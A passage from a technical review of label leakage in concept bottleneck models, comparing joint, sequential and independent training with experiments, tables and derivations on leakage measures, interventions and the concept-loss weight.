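Part of the gap between the two floors could come from the measurement, though. The sigmoid is invertible, so a logit and its probability contain exactly the same information about the label, and in theory converting one into the other leaves CTL unchanged. In practice, Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points, and differences between probabilities very close to 1 may be too small to register in the estimate. The measurement is unlikely to explain the whole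 gap, because the heads also behave differently. On TabularToy with $\lambda = 5$, the intervention score was 0.301 for a logit model and zero for a soft model of nearly the same accuracy.

A second research group found the same downward trend with another measure. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

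This measure is the information that all the outputs together add about the label once all the true concepts are known. The estimate compares the losses of two classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the true concepts plus the outputs. Unlike CTL, this measure is zero whenever the concepts determine the label, so it can detect leakage only when the concept set is incomplete.

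Makonnen and colleagues generated 10,000 examples with 1,000 input columns. Only the first 160 columns influenced the concepts, but the label also depended on the rest. In joint soft models trained on these data, leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, regardless of the number of concepts. They call the experiment preliminary, and it uses only synthetic data, but the agreement between the two measures matters because they can disagree about whether a model leaks at all.

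The trend can reverse when the concept loss doesn't act on what the head receives. In a concept embedding model, a variant of the concept bottleneck model, the encoder produces two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". The model mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability and passes the mixture to the head, but the concept loss applies only to the probability. When Parisini and colleagues raised $\lambda$ in these models, CTL and ICL fell for the probabilities, but the vectors became more informative about other concepts.

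The score used for the vectors doesn't subtract the information that the true concepts share with each other. If the concepts are correlated, part of the increase could come from each vector representing its own concept better. Even so, we can't conclude much about such a model from a low leakage score for its probabilities, because its head doesn't use them directly.

### Missing concepts and heads that are too simple

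Parisini and colleagues measured the effect of an incomplete concept set by removing about a third of the concepts from the synthetic data sets and a large share from CUB and HAM10K, then training soft models on each data set with three different weights on the concept loss. In a separate experiment, they kept every concept but changed the label in the synthetic data sets to a non-linear function of the concepts, which a linear head can't reproduce. The table gives the concept oracle's accuracy in both experiments. With all the concepts and a suitable head, its accuracy was between 99.9% and 100%.

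| Data set | Oracle with concepts missing | Linear oracle, non-linear label |
|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| dSprites | 74.9% | 80.7% |
| 3dshapes | 65.5% | 85.9% |
| CUB | 83.6% | not tested |
| HAM10K | 84.0% | not tested |

Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 combinations of data set and weight, most clearly at low and intermediate weights. At low weights, the models predicted the label about as well as models with the complete set, so leakage made up for nearly everything the missing concepts would have contributed. At high weights, label accuracy fell, and Parisini and colleagues warn that raising the weight $\lambda$ on an incomplete concept set doesn't generally prevent leakage. If no head predicts the label well from the true concepts and no further annotations are available, they advise against using a concept-based model for that task.

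A head that is too simple increased leakage in 7 of 9 combinations, and a high $\lambda$ was generally not enough to compensate. An invented example shows how the encoder can do the head's work. Let the label be 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear head can get all four cases right from the true concepts, but it can from these outputs:

| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $y$ | $\hat{c}_1$ | $\hat{c}_2$ | $\hat{c}_1 + \hat{c}_2$ |
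|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Every output rounds to the right value, and a head that predicts 1 when the sum exceeds 1.25 is always correct. The encoder conveys the non-linear rule by assigning each concept a lower probability when both are present. As $\lambda$ rises, outputs such as 0.4 and 0.6 add more to the training loss, so a soft model has to abandon this solution or encode it in smaller differences between outputs. A logit model can encode the same rule with values such as $-10$, 10 and 50, for which the concept loss is close to zero.

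Developers often choose a linear head because its weights are easy to interpret, but those weights can be misleading if the concepts they apply to are distorted.

A simple head can also make interventions less effective without any leakage. This happened when Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer head of their x-ray models with a linear one, even in independent models. They couldn't explain it, but the linear head may miss part of the rule connecting the findings to the grade. The intervention score accounts for such cases by comparing a model's head with an oracle of the same form.

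### Why values of λ don't transfer

Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$ both for the x-ray control, which they expected to fail, and for their main joint model on the bird photographs. These choices are consistent because the same value has different effects in the two experiments.

Some of the difference comes from the number of concepts. Koh and colleagues sum the losses of all the concepts, whereas other developers may average them. For $k$ concepts, a weight of $\lambda$ on the sum equals a weight of $k\lambda$ on the average. The equivalent weight on the average was 0.1 for the x-ray control, 1.12 for the bird model and 10 for the main x-ray model. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also sums the losses and mostly uses $\lambda = 1$ for data sets with 7 to 112 concepts, which equals a weight of 7 to 112 on the average.

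Converting sums to averages doesn't make the weights equivalent, because a head can combine small distortions from many outputs. Suppose a linear head gives $k$ logits the same weight $w$, and predicting the label better requires a shift of $\Delta$ in the head's total. The cheapest way to produce it is to move each logit by $\Delta/(wk)$. Near the point where $q = p$, moving a logit by a small amount $\delta$ raises the loss for that concept by about $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)\delta^2$. If every concept is equally uncertain, the total cost is

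$$\lambda \cdot k \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\left(\frac{\Delta}{wk}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda\,p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}{2w^2k}$$

With the same $\lambda$ on a summed concept loss, the penalty for leaking a given signal is inversely proportional to the number of concepts, so it is about one eleventh as large with 112 outputs as with ten. If the loss is averaged over the concepts instead, the penalty is about 1/125 as large.

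The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the scales of the two losses. For the x-rays, both losses are squared errors and the grade runs from 0 to 3. If the same grades ran from 0 to 30, the label loss would be 100 times as large, and the main model's $\lambda = 1$ would have the effect that the control's $\lambda = 0.01$ has now.

Classification losses are on a different scale again. A model that guesses uniformly on the bird photographs has a label loss of $\log 200$, or 5.3, and a summed concept loss of $112 \log 2$, or 78, which $\lambda = 0.01$ reduces to 0.78. The label loss therefore starts out almost seven times as large as the weighted concept loss. These figures are approximate, because Koh and colleagues also reweighted the concept losses to make up for the rarity of most attributes. On the x-rays, where they standardised the findings, a model that always predicts the average has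 a concept loss of 10 and a label loss of at most 2.25. With $\lambda = 1$, the concept loss is therefore at least four times as large as the label loss.

A value of $\lambda$ is therefore informative only within one data set and one implementation. For example, the threshold of 10 above which Parisini and colleagues had problems is no guide to other implementations. When comparing studies, it makes more sense to use the leakage scores the models reached.

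### How the choice of λ can favour leakage

Developers usually choose $\lambda$ by trying several values and comparing the results. Koh and colleagues kept the model with the highest label accuracy on validation data, provided its concept accuracy stayed high. But the beak example shows that a model can leak heavily without making a single concept error. If several models have high enough concept accuracy, the one that leaks most may well predict the label best, and this rule would then select it.

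Validation data do not protect against leakage. They expose patterns that hold only in the training set, but leaked information is often real evidence about the label that also helps on new images. For example, a radiologist's ten findings may omit something visible in the x-ray, and a concept output that encodes it will improve predictions for new patients too.

The pressure to select leaky models depends on how much a lower weight improves accuracy. Koh and colleagues found little trade-off between concept and label error on the x-rays. On the bird photographs, joint models with a sufficiently low $\lambda$ had lower label error, so their selection rule would tend to favour low weights. According to the caption to their intervention results for the birds, interventions improved the other models but not the joint model they selected. The weight may not be the only cause, since the percentile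 rule may also have hampered interventions on that model.

Other steps besides choosing $\lambda$ also favour label accuracy. In each x-ray training run, Koh and colleagues saved the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation error in the grade. For the joint bird models, they also chose the learning rate and regularisation strength by label accuracy. Two developers who use the same $\lambda$ can therefore get different amounts of leakage.

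Weighting concept accuracy equally with label accuracy when choosing a model doesn't solve the problem. Kalampalikis and colleagues rank their candidate models by each measure, then average the two ranks. Their results include a pair of models on which such a rule would fail. The models classify photographs of clothing into ten classes using eight concepts, which can't distinguish, for example, a T-shirt from a pullover. The true concepts allow an accuracy of only 60%.

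| Model | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 91.2% | 96.7% |
| Model whose head links each class only to chosen concepts | 57.1% | 99.1% |

The standard model must be leaking, since it exceeds the ceiling by 31 percentage points. Yet the two models tie on average rank, because each comes first on one measure and second on the other. Koh and colleagues' rule would select the standard model unless the developer required a concept accuracy above 96.7%.

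A developer can avoid this by adding a criterion that responds to leakage, such as CTL, ICL or the intervention score, and by comparing label accuracy with the concept oracle's. If the concept set is incomplete, the developer has to decide how much label accuracy to give up to limit leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga found on CUB that models that limit leakage lose more label accuracy when concepts are missing.

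## Sequential training: leakage from an encoder that never saw the label

Joint training gives the label some influence over the encoder however large $\lambda$ is, while sequential training gives it none. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) expresses a common view, that sequential training mitigates leakage because the concept predictor is trained separately.

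But label information also reaches the concept outputs without the label gradient. The encoder computes these outputs from the input, which contains plenty of information about the label, and the concept loss doesn't require the encoder to remove it. The loss rewards outputs from which the concept can be predicted, even if they also carry other information that the head can use. Almudévar and colleagues add a requirement to their own model that the concept loss lacks, which is that the outputs can also be predicted from the concept.

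### Distance from the decision boundary

Suppose the encoder is linear, so that the logit for a concept is $\ell = w \cdot x + b$. The decision boundary is the surface where $\ell = 0$ and the output is 0.5. An input's signed distance from that surface is $d = (w \cdot x + b)/\lVert w \rVert$, so the soft output is

$$\hat{c} = \sigma(\lVert w \rVert\, d)$$

If the encoder classifies every input correctly, the concept depends only on which side of the boundary the input lies, but the output also depends on the input's distance from the boundary. With $\lVert w \rVert = 1$, inputs at distances of 1 and 2 have outputs of 0.73 and 0.88. The output for "black wings" might be higher for a jet-black species than for a sooty one, although annotators mark the concept as present for both.

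The amount of leakage follows from the chain rule for mutual information. The concept is a function of $d$, and the sigmoid is invertible, so

$$I(\hat{c}; y) - I(c; y) = I(d; y \mid c)$$

The left-hand side is the excess that CTL measures, before division by $H(y)$. It is positive whenever distance helps predict the label among inputs with the same concept value. If the label varies only parallel to the boundary, this output doesn't leak.

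With several concepts, the head receives several distances, each along a different direction. If the weight vectors span the input space, which requires at least as many outputs as input dimensions, the head can solve for the entire input. In a deep network, the logit is usually a linear function of the last hidden layer, so the same reasoning applies to distances in that layer.

Mahinpei and colleagues, who proposed this explanation, overstate the effect when they describe it as unavoidable for soft outputs. If the input determines the concept, further training tends to increase $\lVert w \rVert$ and push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. With $\lVert w \rVert = 10$, the outputs at distances of 1 and 2 differ by less than 0.0001, which would be hard for a head to use. With logit outputs, the difference remains easy to use, since the logits would be 10 and 20. Mahinpei and colleagues themselves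 found that the amount of leakage depends on modelling choices such as the output function.

### Odd and even digits

Mahinpei and colleagues' best-known experiment uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. The label is whether the digit is odd or even, and the two concepts are "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and the test data and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts are therefore false for every image, so a head given their true values could only guess, with an expected accuracy of 50%.

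They first trained the encoder, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units and sigmoid outputs. They then froze it and trained a head of the same design on its outputs. The head reached 69% test accuracy.

To find out what it was using, they computed the first principal component of the images, the direction in which the images vary most. An image's position along this direction predicts parity with 86% accuracy on its own. The "is 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with that position, and the "is 5" output had a correlation of −0.67. The outputs roughly tracked the main difference between the images, which happens to be related to parity.

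It may seem odd that the outputs varied at all, since the annotation was "absent" for every image. A linear encoder that starts with all its weights at zero shows why. Its first output is 0.5 for every image, so the average gradient of the concept loss with respect to $w$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average image. After one training step of size $\eta$, the logit of an image $x$ is

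$$\ell = -\frac{\eta}{2}\,(\bar{x} \cdot x + 1)$$

The training step lowers every logit, but by more for images that overlap strongly with the average image. This moves every output towards the right answer, and already makes the outputs differ according to the images' appearance.

This experiment shows that leakage doesn't need a label gradient, but it is an extreme case. The two concepts have identical annotations, so the "is 4" and "is 5" outputs differ only because of their random starting weights. The encoder could not learn either concept, so we can't infer from the 69% how much an encoder leaks when it has learned its concepts well.

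*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) turns the idea of testing irrelevant concepts into a score for ordinary data sets. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. It then fits linear classifiers to the first concept, the first two, and so on, and compares the accuracy from the model's outputs with the accuracy from the true values. If the model's outputs for the weakest concepts predict the label much better than the true values do, those concepts are leaking.

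### When the outputs reproduce the input

In a second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the encoder does learn its concepts. The inputs are points in a plane, divided into three groups of 300, and the three concepts record which group a point belongs to. About 60% of the points have a positive label, and the boundary between positive and negative points cuts across the groups.

The encoder assigned 87.0% of the test points to the right group. Mahinpei and colleagues trained it with squared error and no sigmoid to make the geometry easier to see, then repeated the experiment with sigmoid outputs. They compared the resulting label predictions with those of networks given the true concepts or the two features.

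| What the label prediction uses | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Concept outputs with a sigmoid | 89.5% |
| Concept outputs without a sigmoid | 95.9% |
| The two features | 99.3% |

The head predicted the label much better from imperfect concept predictions than a network could from the correct concepts. Every point belongs to exactly one group, so the three annotations always add up to 1, and after training the outputs without a sigmoid also added up to nearly 1. That left them with two independent dimensions, the same number as the input. When Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the outputs, the original plane was only slightly bent, and the boundary between positive and negative points was almost intact.

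The three true concepts allow only 74.5% accuracy, so a developer who compared only the 95.9% with the 99.3% might wrongly conclude that they explain the label almost completely. The sigmoid lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points because it squeezes together data points that are far from a concept's boundary, which makes the label boundary harder to learn. Accuracy was still 15 percentage points above what the true concepts allow.

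This can happen even when the concepts are meaningless. In a third experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, again with parity as the label, and defined each concept by a random hyperplane. For each concept, they gave every pixel a random weight between 0 and 1 and marked the concept as present in an image if the weighted sum of the image's pixels fell below a random threshold. They then trained an encoder on these concepts and a head on the encoder's soft outputs, ten times for each number of concepts.

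| Random concepts | Label accuracy from soft outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% |
| 2 | 71.6% |
| 5 | 80.6% |
| 10 | 82.7% |
| 50 | 89.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

A similar network that received all 784 pixels reached 99%. Some of the accuracy in the table does not come from leakage, because the concepts are somewhat relevant to parity. All the weights are positive, so each concept mostly reflects how much ink a digit contains, and 0 and 6 usually contain more than 1 and 7. A better measure of leakage is how much higher accuracy is with soft outputs than with hard ones. This gap grew from 3.4 points with one concept to 14.1 with 100, which fits the geometric account, in which each additional output gives the head a distance in another direction.

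*VLG-CBM* (2024) extends this argument with a theoretical analysis, finding that even an untrained concept layer can leak. To reduce leakage, it limits the number of concepts that effectively contribute to a prediction.

This matters for the many recent models with hundreds of concepts and no human annotations. In a label-free concept bottleneck model, a language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text, supplies the target values. The developer fits a concept layer to these scores on top of a frozen image network, then fits a linear head to the concept layer's outputs. Parisini and colleagues point out that this is sequential training, and that the geometry of the image representations can leak into the concept outputs.

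A test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* bears them out. It shuffled the CLIP scores for 892 concepts across the images of CIFAR-100 and retrained a label-free model. Accuracy was 65.3%, almost the same as with the correct scores and far above the 1% expected by chance. The concept names evidently had little to do with how the model classified images. Part of the reason may be that the concept outputs are standardised before they reach the head, which magnifies even tiny differences between images. The test had to switch off a quality check that would normally have discarded every shuffled concept. That check would catch concepts the layer failed to learn, but an output that passes may still contain information beyond its concept.

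### Separating distance from uncertainty

A soft output can differ from 0 or 1 because of the input's distance from the boundary, or because the input may not show whether the concept is present, as when a wing is out of sight. In the second case, even a perfectly trained encoder should give an intermediate probability. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to keep this uncertainty while removing other variation in the soft outputs.

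Four synthetic datasets each consist of points in a plane, with two equally common labels. In all four, the true concepts are useless for predicting the label.

- Blobs: four clusters at heights of about −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept separates the upper two from the lower two, and each pair contains one cluster of each label.
- NoConceptBlobs: the concepts are absent everywhere, as in the digit experiment.
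- AmbiguousBlobs: like Blobs, but the middle two clusters lie so close to the concept boundary that they overlap slightly.
- OverlappingBlobs: for one label, the clusters with and without the concept lie on top of each other, so the input doesn't reveal the concept. For the other label, it is clear.

They also repeated the digit experiment with 3 and 4 as the concepts instead of 4 and 5, once with those two digits left out and once with all ten digits included. The head was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the three training examples with the most similar concept outputs and takes their majority label. It needs no training, so a poor result can't be due to a head network that failed to converge.

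Lockhart and colleagues' remedy uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the encoder on each input many times with random units switched off and averages the results. They compared averaging the probabilities with rounding each one to 0 or 1 before averaging. The second method gives the fraction of passes that predict the concept is present.

| Data | Hard outputs | Vote | Soft outputs | Averaged soft outputs |
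|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 49.5% | 49.7% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| NoConceptBlobs | 47.4% | 48.7% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| AmbiguousBlobs | 48.6% | 59.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| OverlappingBlobs | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Digits without 3 and 4 | 50.5% | 50.2% | 67.3% | 64.9% |
| All digits | 59.6% | 59.8% | 64.2% | 62.7% |

On Blobs, the encoder predicts the concept easily, but its soft outputs still reflect how high each point lies, so the head can tell the clusters apart. Voting across dropout runs brings accuracy back to chance. Each run in effect moves the boundary a little, but points well away from it get the same vote every time, so their average vote is 0 or 1 at any distance. Averaging the probabilities instead preserves the distances and hardly reduces the leakage. The label information on Blobs must therefore come from differences among confident predictions, since uncertainty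 about the concept would have remained in the averaged votes.

It does survive on OverlappingBlobs, where accuracy rises from 51.9% with hard outputs to 95.2% with the vote. Uncertainty is also informative on AmbiguousBlobs, but the vote recovers only about 11 percentage points, presumably because most data points are far enough from the boundary for the votes to be nearly unanimous.

Lockhart and colleagues regard the vote as free of leakage, but whether it is depends on the definition. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that soft outputs add about the label once the hard concepts are known. By that definition, and by the one based on true concepts, the vote leaks heavily on OverlappingBlobs, because the concepts alone allow only 50% accuracy.

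The stricter definition matters in practice because interventions can remove information the head depends on, even when the uncertainty is genuine. A head trained on these votes learns that an uncertain concept means one label and a clear concept means the other. If a user then supplies the true concept for every point, all the concepts become clear, so the head predicts the same label everywhere and accuracy should fall to about 50%.

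The digit results confirm Mahinpei and colleagues' finding with a different head and over ten runs, in which accuracy with soft outputs ranged from 65.2% to 71.3%. They also suggest that leakage is weaker when the encoder has examples of its concepts to learn from. With all ten digits, the true concepts allow about 60% accuracy, because a head can classify the 3s and 4s correctly and must guess the rest. Soft outputs add less than 5 points to this, compared with 17 when the 3s and 4s are missing. If the head gets every 3 and 4 right, its accuracy on the other eight digits is only about 55%.

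### Why sequential models can stay close to the oracle

These results seem to conflict with the single-finding x-ray experiment of Margeloiu and colleagues, who concluded that sequential models perform about as well as the concept oracle. But their sequential models did slightly better than the oracle on most findings, so the results differ only in how much leakage they show. Several differences between the experiments can explain this.

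One factor is the number of concepts. A single output preserves a single direction in the data, and soft outputs also had only a small advantage over hard ones with one random hyperplane. The two-feature model had as many independent outputs as features, and the label-free model had hundreds.

The annotations also differ. The x-ray findings are graded, so the oracle's inputs already distinguish mild findings from severe ones. The digit and two-feature experiments use yes-or-no concepts, whose annotations discard all such gradations, so an encoder that restores them gains more over the oracle. The form of the outputs can't be the whole explanation, because the x-ray models and the leakiest two-feature model both used unbounded outputs trained with squared error.

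The choice of data probably matters most. Sequential leakage helps only if the label varies along the directions that the encoder measures. Mahinpei and colleagues drew a label boundary that cuts across their three groups, and Lockhart and colleagues placed clusters with different labels at different distances from the concept boundary. Both teams wanted to expose the effect, so they chose data in which distance is informative about the label, whereas the x-ray data were not arranged this way.

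Finally, a comparison with the oracle can understate leakage. The oracle receives correct findings, while the sequential head receives the encoder's predictions, including its mistakes. If leakage only offsets those mistakes, the two models will have equal error despite the leakage. The mistakes increase error substantially on the x-rays, where the oracle's error with all ten findings was far below the sequential model's.

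Parisini and colleagues, by contrast, overstate sequential leakage when they write that sequential models are known to leak about as much as joint ones. Their own experiments include no sequential models, and they cite Mahinpei and colleagues, who tested the two schemes on different tasks and never compared them. The x-ray experiment compares both schemes on the same data, and its joint models beat the oracle by a much wider margin than the sequential ones did.

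## Independent training: what it prevents and what still gets through

Under sequential training, the head can learn to use any extra information in the encoder's outputs. Independent training prevents this because the head never trains on those outputs. The outputs still carry the same extra information, though, and the head sometimes responds to it.

### What the head can no longer learn

In Mahinpei and colleagues' odd-and-even experiment, the concepts "is 4" and "is 5" were false for every image, yet a sequential head reached 69% accuracy by using small differences in the concept model's outputs. An independent head would have trained on two zeros for every image, odd or even. If the head were linear and its weights started at zero, they would stay at zero, because each weight's gradient is proportional to its input. The head would then make the same prediction for every image and be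 right half the time.

An independent head learns how the presence or absence of each concept changes the label prediction. If a linear head then receives a probability, it treats the concept as partly present. Extra information in that probability therefore affects the prediction only through the weight the head has already learned for the concept. If the concept and the label are unrelated, that weight is close to zero, so a hidden code such as "0.7 for species A, 0.99 for species B" has almost no effect.

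### One encoder, three heads

Independent training protects less against leakage when the concept and the label are related. Suppose a data set contains two bird species, A and B, in equal numbers, and the concept is "black wings". Annotators examined the live birds and found black wings on 90% of species A and 60% of species B. No photograph shows the wings, but the rest of the bird reveals its species. The best possible encoder outputs 0.9 for every bird of species A and 0.6 for every bird of species B.

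The true concept is a weak predictor of the species. Of the birds with black wings, 60% belong to species A, compared with 20% of the others. Guessing A for black wings and B otherwise is right 65% of the time, and the concept carries about 0.09 bits of information about the label. The encoder's output has a different value for each species, so it carries the full 1 bit, which gives a CTL of 0.91.

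A sequential head learns from these outputs and can place its threshold anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, so it classifies every bird correctly.

An independent logistic head, fitted to the true concepts, computes the log-odds of species A as $-1.39 + 1.79\,c$. Replacing $c$ with 0.9 gives log-odds of 0.23, and replacing it with 0.6 gives −0.31, so this head also classifies every bird correctly, even though it trained only on values of 0 and 1. It is less confident, giving species A a probability of 56% in the first case and 42% in the second.

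If the developer rounds the outputs at 0.5, the same independent head receives a 1 for every bird and always predicts species A.

| Head | Input at test time | Accuracy | Accuracy after correcting the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Probability | 100% | 65% |
| Independent | Probability | 100% | 65% |
| Independent | Probability rounded at 0.5 | 50% | 65% |

Correcting the concept improves the model with hard outputs but makes both models with soft outputs worse, because the true value overwrites the information about the species. The intervention score is zero for all three models, since every head is as accurate on true concepts as the oracle, so the score does not show that corrections will reduce accuracy.

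The success of the independent head with soft outputs doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If the concept has probability $p_A$ in one group and $p_B$ in an equally common second group, the head's log-odds for an output $q$ are

$$q \log\frac{p_A}{p_B} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-p_A}{1-p_B}$$

At $q = p_A$, this expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two concept distributions, which is positive unless they are equal. At $q = p_B$, it is minus the divergence in the other direction, so it is negative. The head therefore separates the groups perfectly whenever $p_A$ and $p_B$ differ, however slightly, as long as the encoder's probabilities are exact.

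Other heads would behave differently. A decision tree trained on zeros and ones normally splits halfway between them, so it rounds the outputs by itself. Training a neural network with several layers on zeros and ones doesn't determine how it treats the values in between. With soft outputs, how well independent training prevents leakage through differences in probability therefore depends on the data and the type of head. It prevents this leakage reliably only when the outputs are hard.

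Researchers don't always distinguish between a model's head and its concept outputs when they describe it as non-leaky. Espinosa Zarlenga writes that independently trained models with soft outputs are commonly agreed to have very little leakage, and uses one as a non-leaky reference. That description may fit the model's head, but not its concept outputs.

An x-ray experiment by Margeloiu and colleagues, which used one finding at a time, suggests that some of this information gets through in practice. The independent model and the concept oracle share a head, yet the independent model had a lower error on six of the ten findings, by up to 0.05, and tied on two. If the concept outputs held no information about the grade beyond the finding, a well-trained oracle should not have a higher error except by chance.

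Averaged over all ten findings, the independent models beat the oracle by only 0.01, far less than the joint models did. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only method that keeps concept bottleneck models interpretable, dependent on their concepts and open to intervention.

Some of the extra information may also be harmless. Koh and colleagues note that most of the findings come from a single radiologist rather than a consensus. An encoder trained on thousands of these readings can average out some of their errors, so its output may describe a knee better than the annotation does. The improvement still counts as leakage under the usual definition, which compares outputs with the annotated values.

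### What rounding removes

Parisini and colleagues measured leakage in independently trained models with hard outputs on TabularToy, dSprites and 3dshapes, using versions of each data set with weakly or strongly related concepts. Across five training runs per version, neither CTL nor ICL differed significantly from zero.

Parisini and colleagues expected the hard models to have near-zero CTL and ICL. In their view, such models cannot leak by definition, because the encoder learns without the label and rounding removes any other extra information. They used the models mainly to check their scores against an older measure, the oracle impurity score, which is computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the output for another. The oracle score was clearly above zero for the same models. The near-zero results are therefore better evidence that CTL and ICL work than that hard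 outputs never leak. The data sets also leave little room for leakage, since their inputs almost completely determine the concepts. Even the soft and logit models in the comparison predicted at least 99% of concept values correctly.

In the bird example, a hard output can leak if black wings occur in 40% of species B instead of 60%. The encoder then outputs 0.9 and 0.4 for the two species, which round to 1 and 0. The hard output identifies the species perfectly, while the true concept allows only 75% accuracy and carries 0.21 bits of information about the species. The CTL is 0.79, and an independent head classifies every bird correctly.

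Rounding removes the differences between outputs on the same side of 0.5. Each rounded output still gives a yes or no about which concept value is more likely given the whole photograph, and that answer can follow the label more closely than the annotation does. Almudévar and colleagues describe rounding as an ad hoc information bottleneck, which fits this case because rounding limits how much information an output can carry but doesn't select for information about the concept. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* correctly treats the decision rules of an independent hard model as free of leakage, because the head learned them from true concepts, but the values the encoder feeds into those rules can still leak.

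Rounding blocks a good deal of leakage even when the label loss reaches the encoder. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* applied its shuffling test to jointly trained hard models, and they stayed at or near chance, unlike the label-free model with continuous outputs.

However, this test is easy for hard outputs to pass. With shuffled annotations, the concept loss pushes the model towards giving every image the same probability for a concept, equal to the concept's overall frequency, which rounds to the same value for every image. The evidence with correct annotations is less clear. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the accuracy of a hard joint model dropped when nearly all of its 143 concepts had been replaced with their true values. Leakage could have caused the drop, but so could training the head on the encoder's outputs instead of on true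 concepts.

### Correcting every concept

An independent head avoids that second problem, which helps explain why Koh and colleagues' independent x-ray model had the lowest error once all ten findings were corrected. Without interventions, it did slightly worse than the sequential and joint models.

At that point the encoder no longer matters, and the independent model is the concept oracle. A head of the same form trained on other inputs can't be expected to beat it. The comparison therefore measures how far the sequential and joint heads depart from the rule that connects true findings to grades.

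Leakage may be one reason that heads trained on the encoder's outputs gain less from a radiologist's corrections than independently trained heads do. Another possible reason is that they adapt to the encoder's mistakes. If the encoder predicts one finding poorly, a head trained on its outputs learns to give that finding less weight, even when a radiologist later supplies the correct value. The independent model's advantage is useful in practice, but we can't use its size as a measure of leakage.

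The comparison on bird photographs is harder to interpret, partly because only the sequential and joint models needed the percentile rule. Koh and colleagues also corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only when the relevant part of the bird was visible. They call the results optimistic because they assume that users make no mistakes and that all birds of a species have the same concept values.

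### Many hard concepts can describe the data

A single hard concept carries at most one bit of information, but a large set of them can carry far more than a label requires. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this by also training networks to predict whether a digit is even from the binary values of the random concepts in their digit experiment.

| Random concepts | Label accuracy from binary values |
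|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% |
| 2 | 65.3% |
| 5 | 72.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% |
| 50 | 78.2% |
| 100 | 78.3% |

The concepts have no meaning, yet together they predict the label fairly well. Each one roughly indicates whether a digit contains more ink than some threshold, so many concepts with different thresholds together measure the amount of ink quite precisely. This would also explain why accuracy barely rises between 50 and 100 concepts, since measuring the ink more finely adds little.

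By the usual definition nothing has leaked here, because the information is in the concept values themselves. But someone who reads the concept names faces a similar problem, because high accuracy from many hard concepts doesn't show that the label depends on what those concepts mean. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may always be an issue with neural-network concept encoders, whatever form the outputs take. The risk grows with the size of the concept set. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses 143 concepts for ten classes and 892 for 100, although four yes-or-no concepts are enough to distinguish ten classes.

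### When the annotations contain the label

Independent training keeps the label loss away from the encoder, but the label can also reach it through the concept annotations. This happens when every example of a class has the same concept values, as in the usual version of CUB. If $c_{s,j}$ is the value of concept $j$ for species $s$, the probability that minimises the concept loss is

$$P(c_j = 1 \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, c_{s,j}$$

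An encoder can therefore predict every concept by working out the species and looking up its attributes.

CTL can't detect when the encoder derives hard outputs from the species. The species determines each true concept, so the concept already carries as much information about the species label as a yes-or-no value with its frequency can. A hard output that matches the true concept therefore has a CTL of zero, however the encoder produced it.

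The annotations can even be wrong for particular birds. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* that male and female mallards share one set of concept values despite looking different. When an attribute differs between the sexes, an encoder can match the annotation for both only by relying on something other than the visible attribute.

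An experiment by Koh and colleagues suggests that encoders do pick up such cues. The researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species had its own type of background, such as a forest path, and in the test images they shuffled these pairings.

| Training | Label error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | 0.627 | – |
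| Joint | 0.482 | 0.069 |
| Sequential | 0.496 | 0.072 |
| Independent | 0.482 | 0.072 |

On the original photographs, the independent encoder's concept error was 0.034, less than half its error on the pasted images. Pasted images may be harder in general, but the independent encoder was no more robust to the new backgrounds than the joint one. Background information seems to have entered its concept outputs even though it was trained without the label loss. Koh and colleagues emphasise that all three bottleneck models still beat the end-to-end network. Their explanation is that several species share each concept, so a concept is less closely tied to one background than a species is.

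Using annotations for individual photographs weakens this route. In the informal CUB experiment that did so, sequential models identified about 40% of the birds, compared with 76% for Koh and colleagues' sequential models, which were trained on majority values. This gap is probably due partly to species information in the annotations and partly to noise in the individual annotations, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

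### Which pixels the encoder uses

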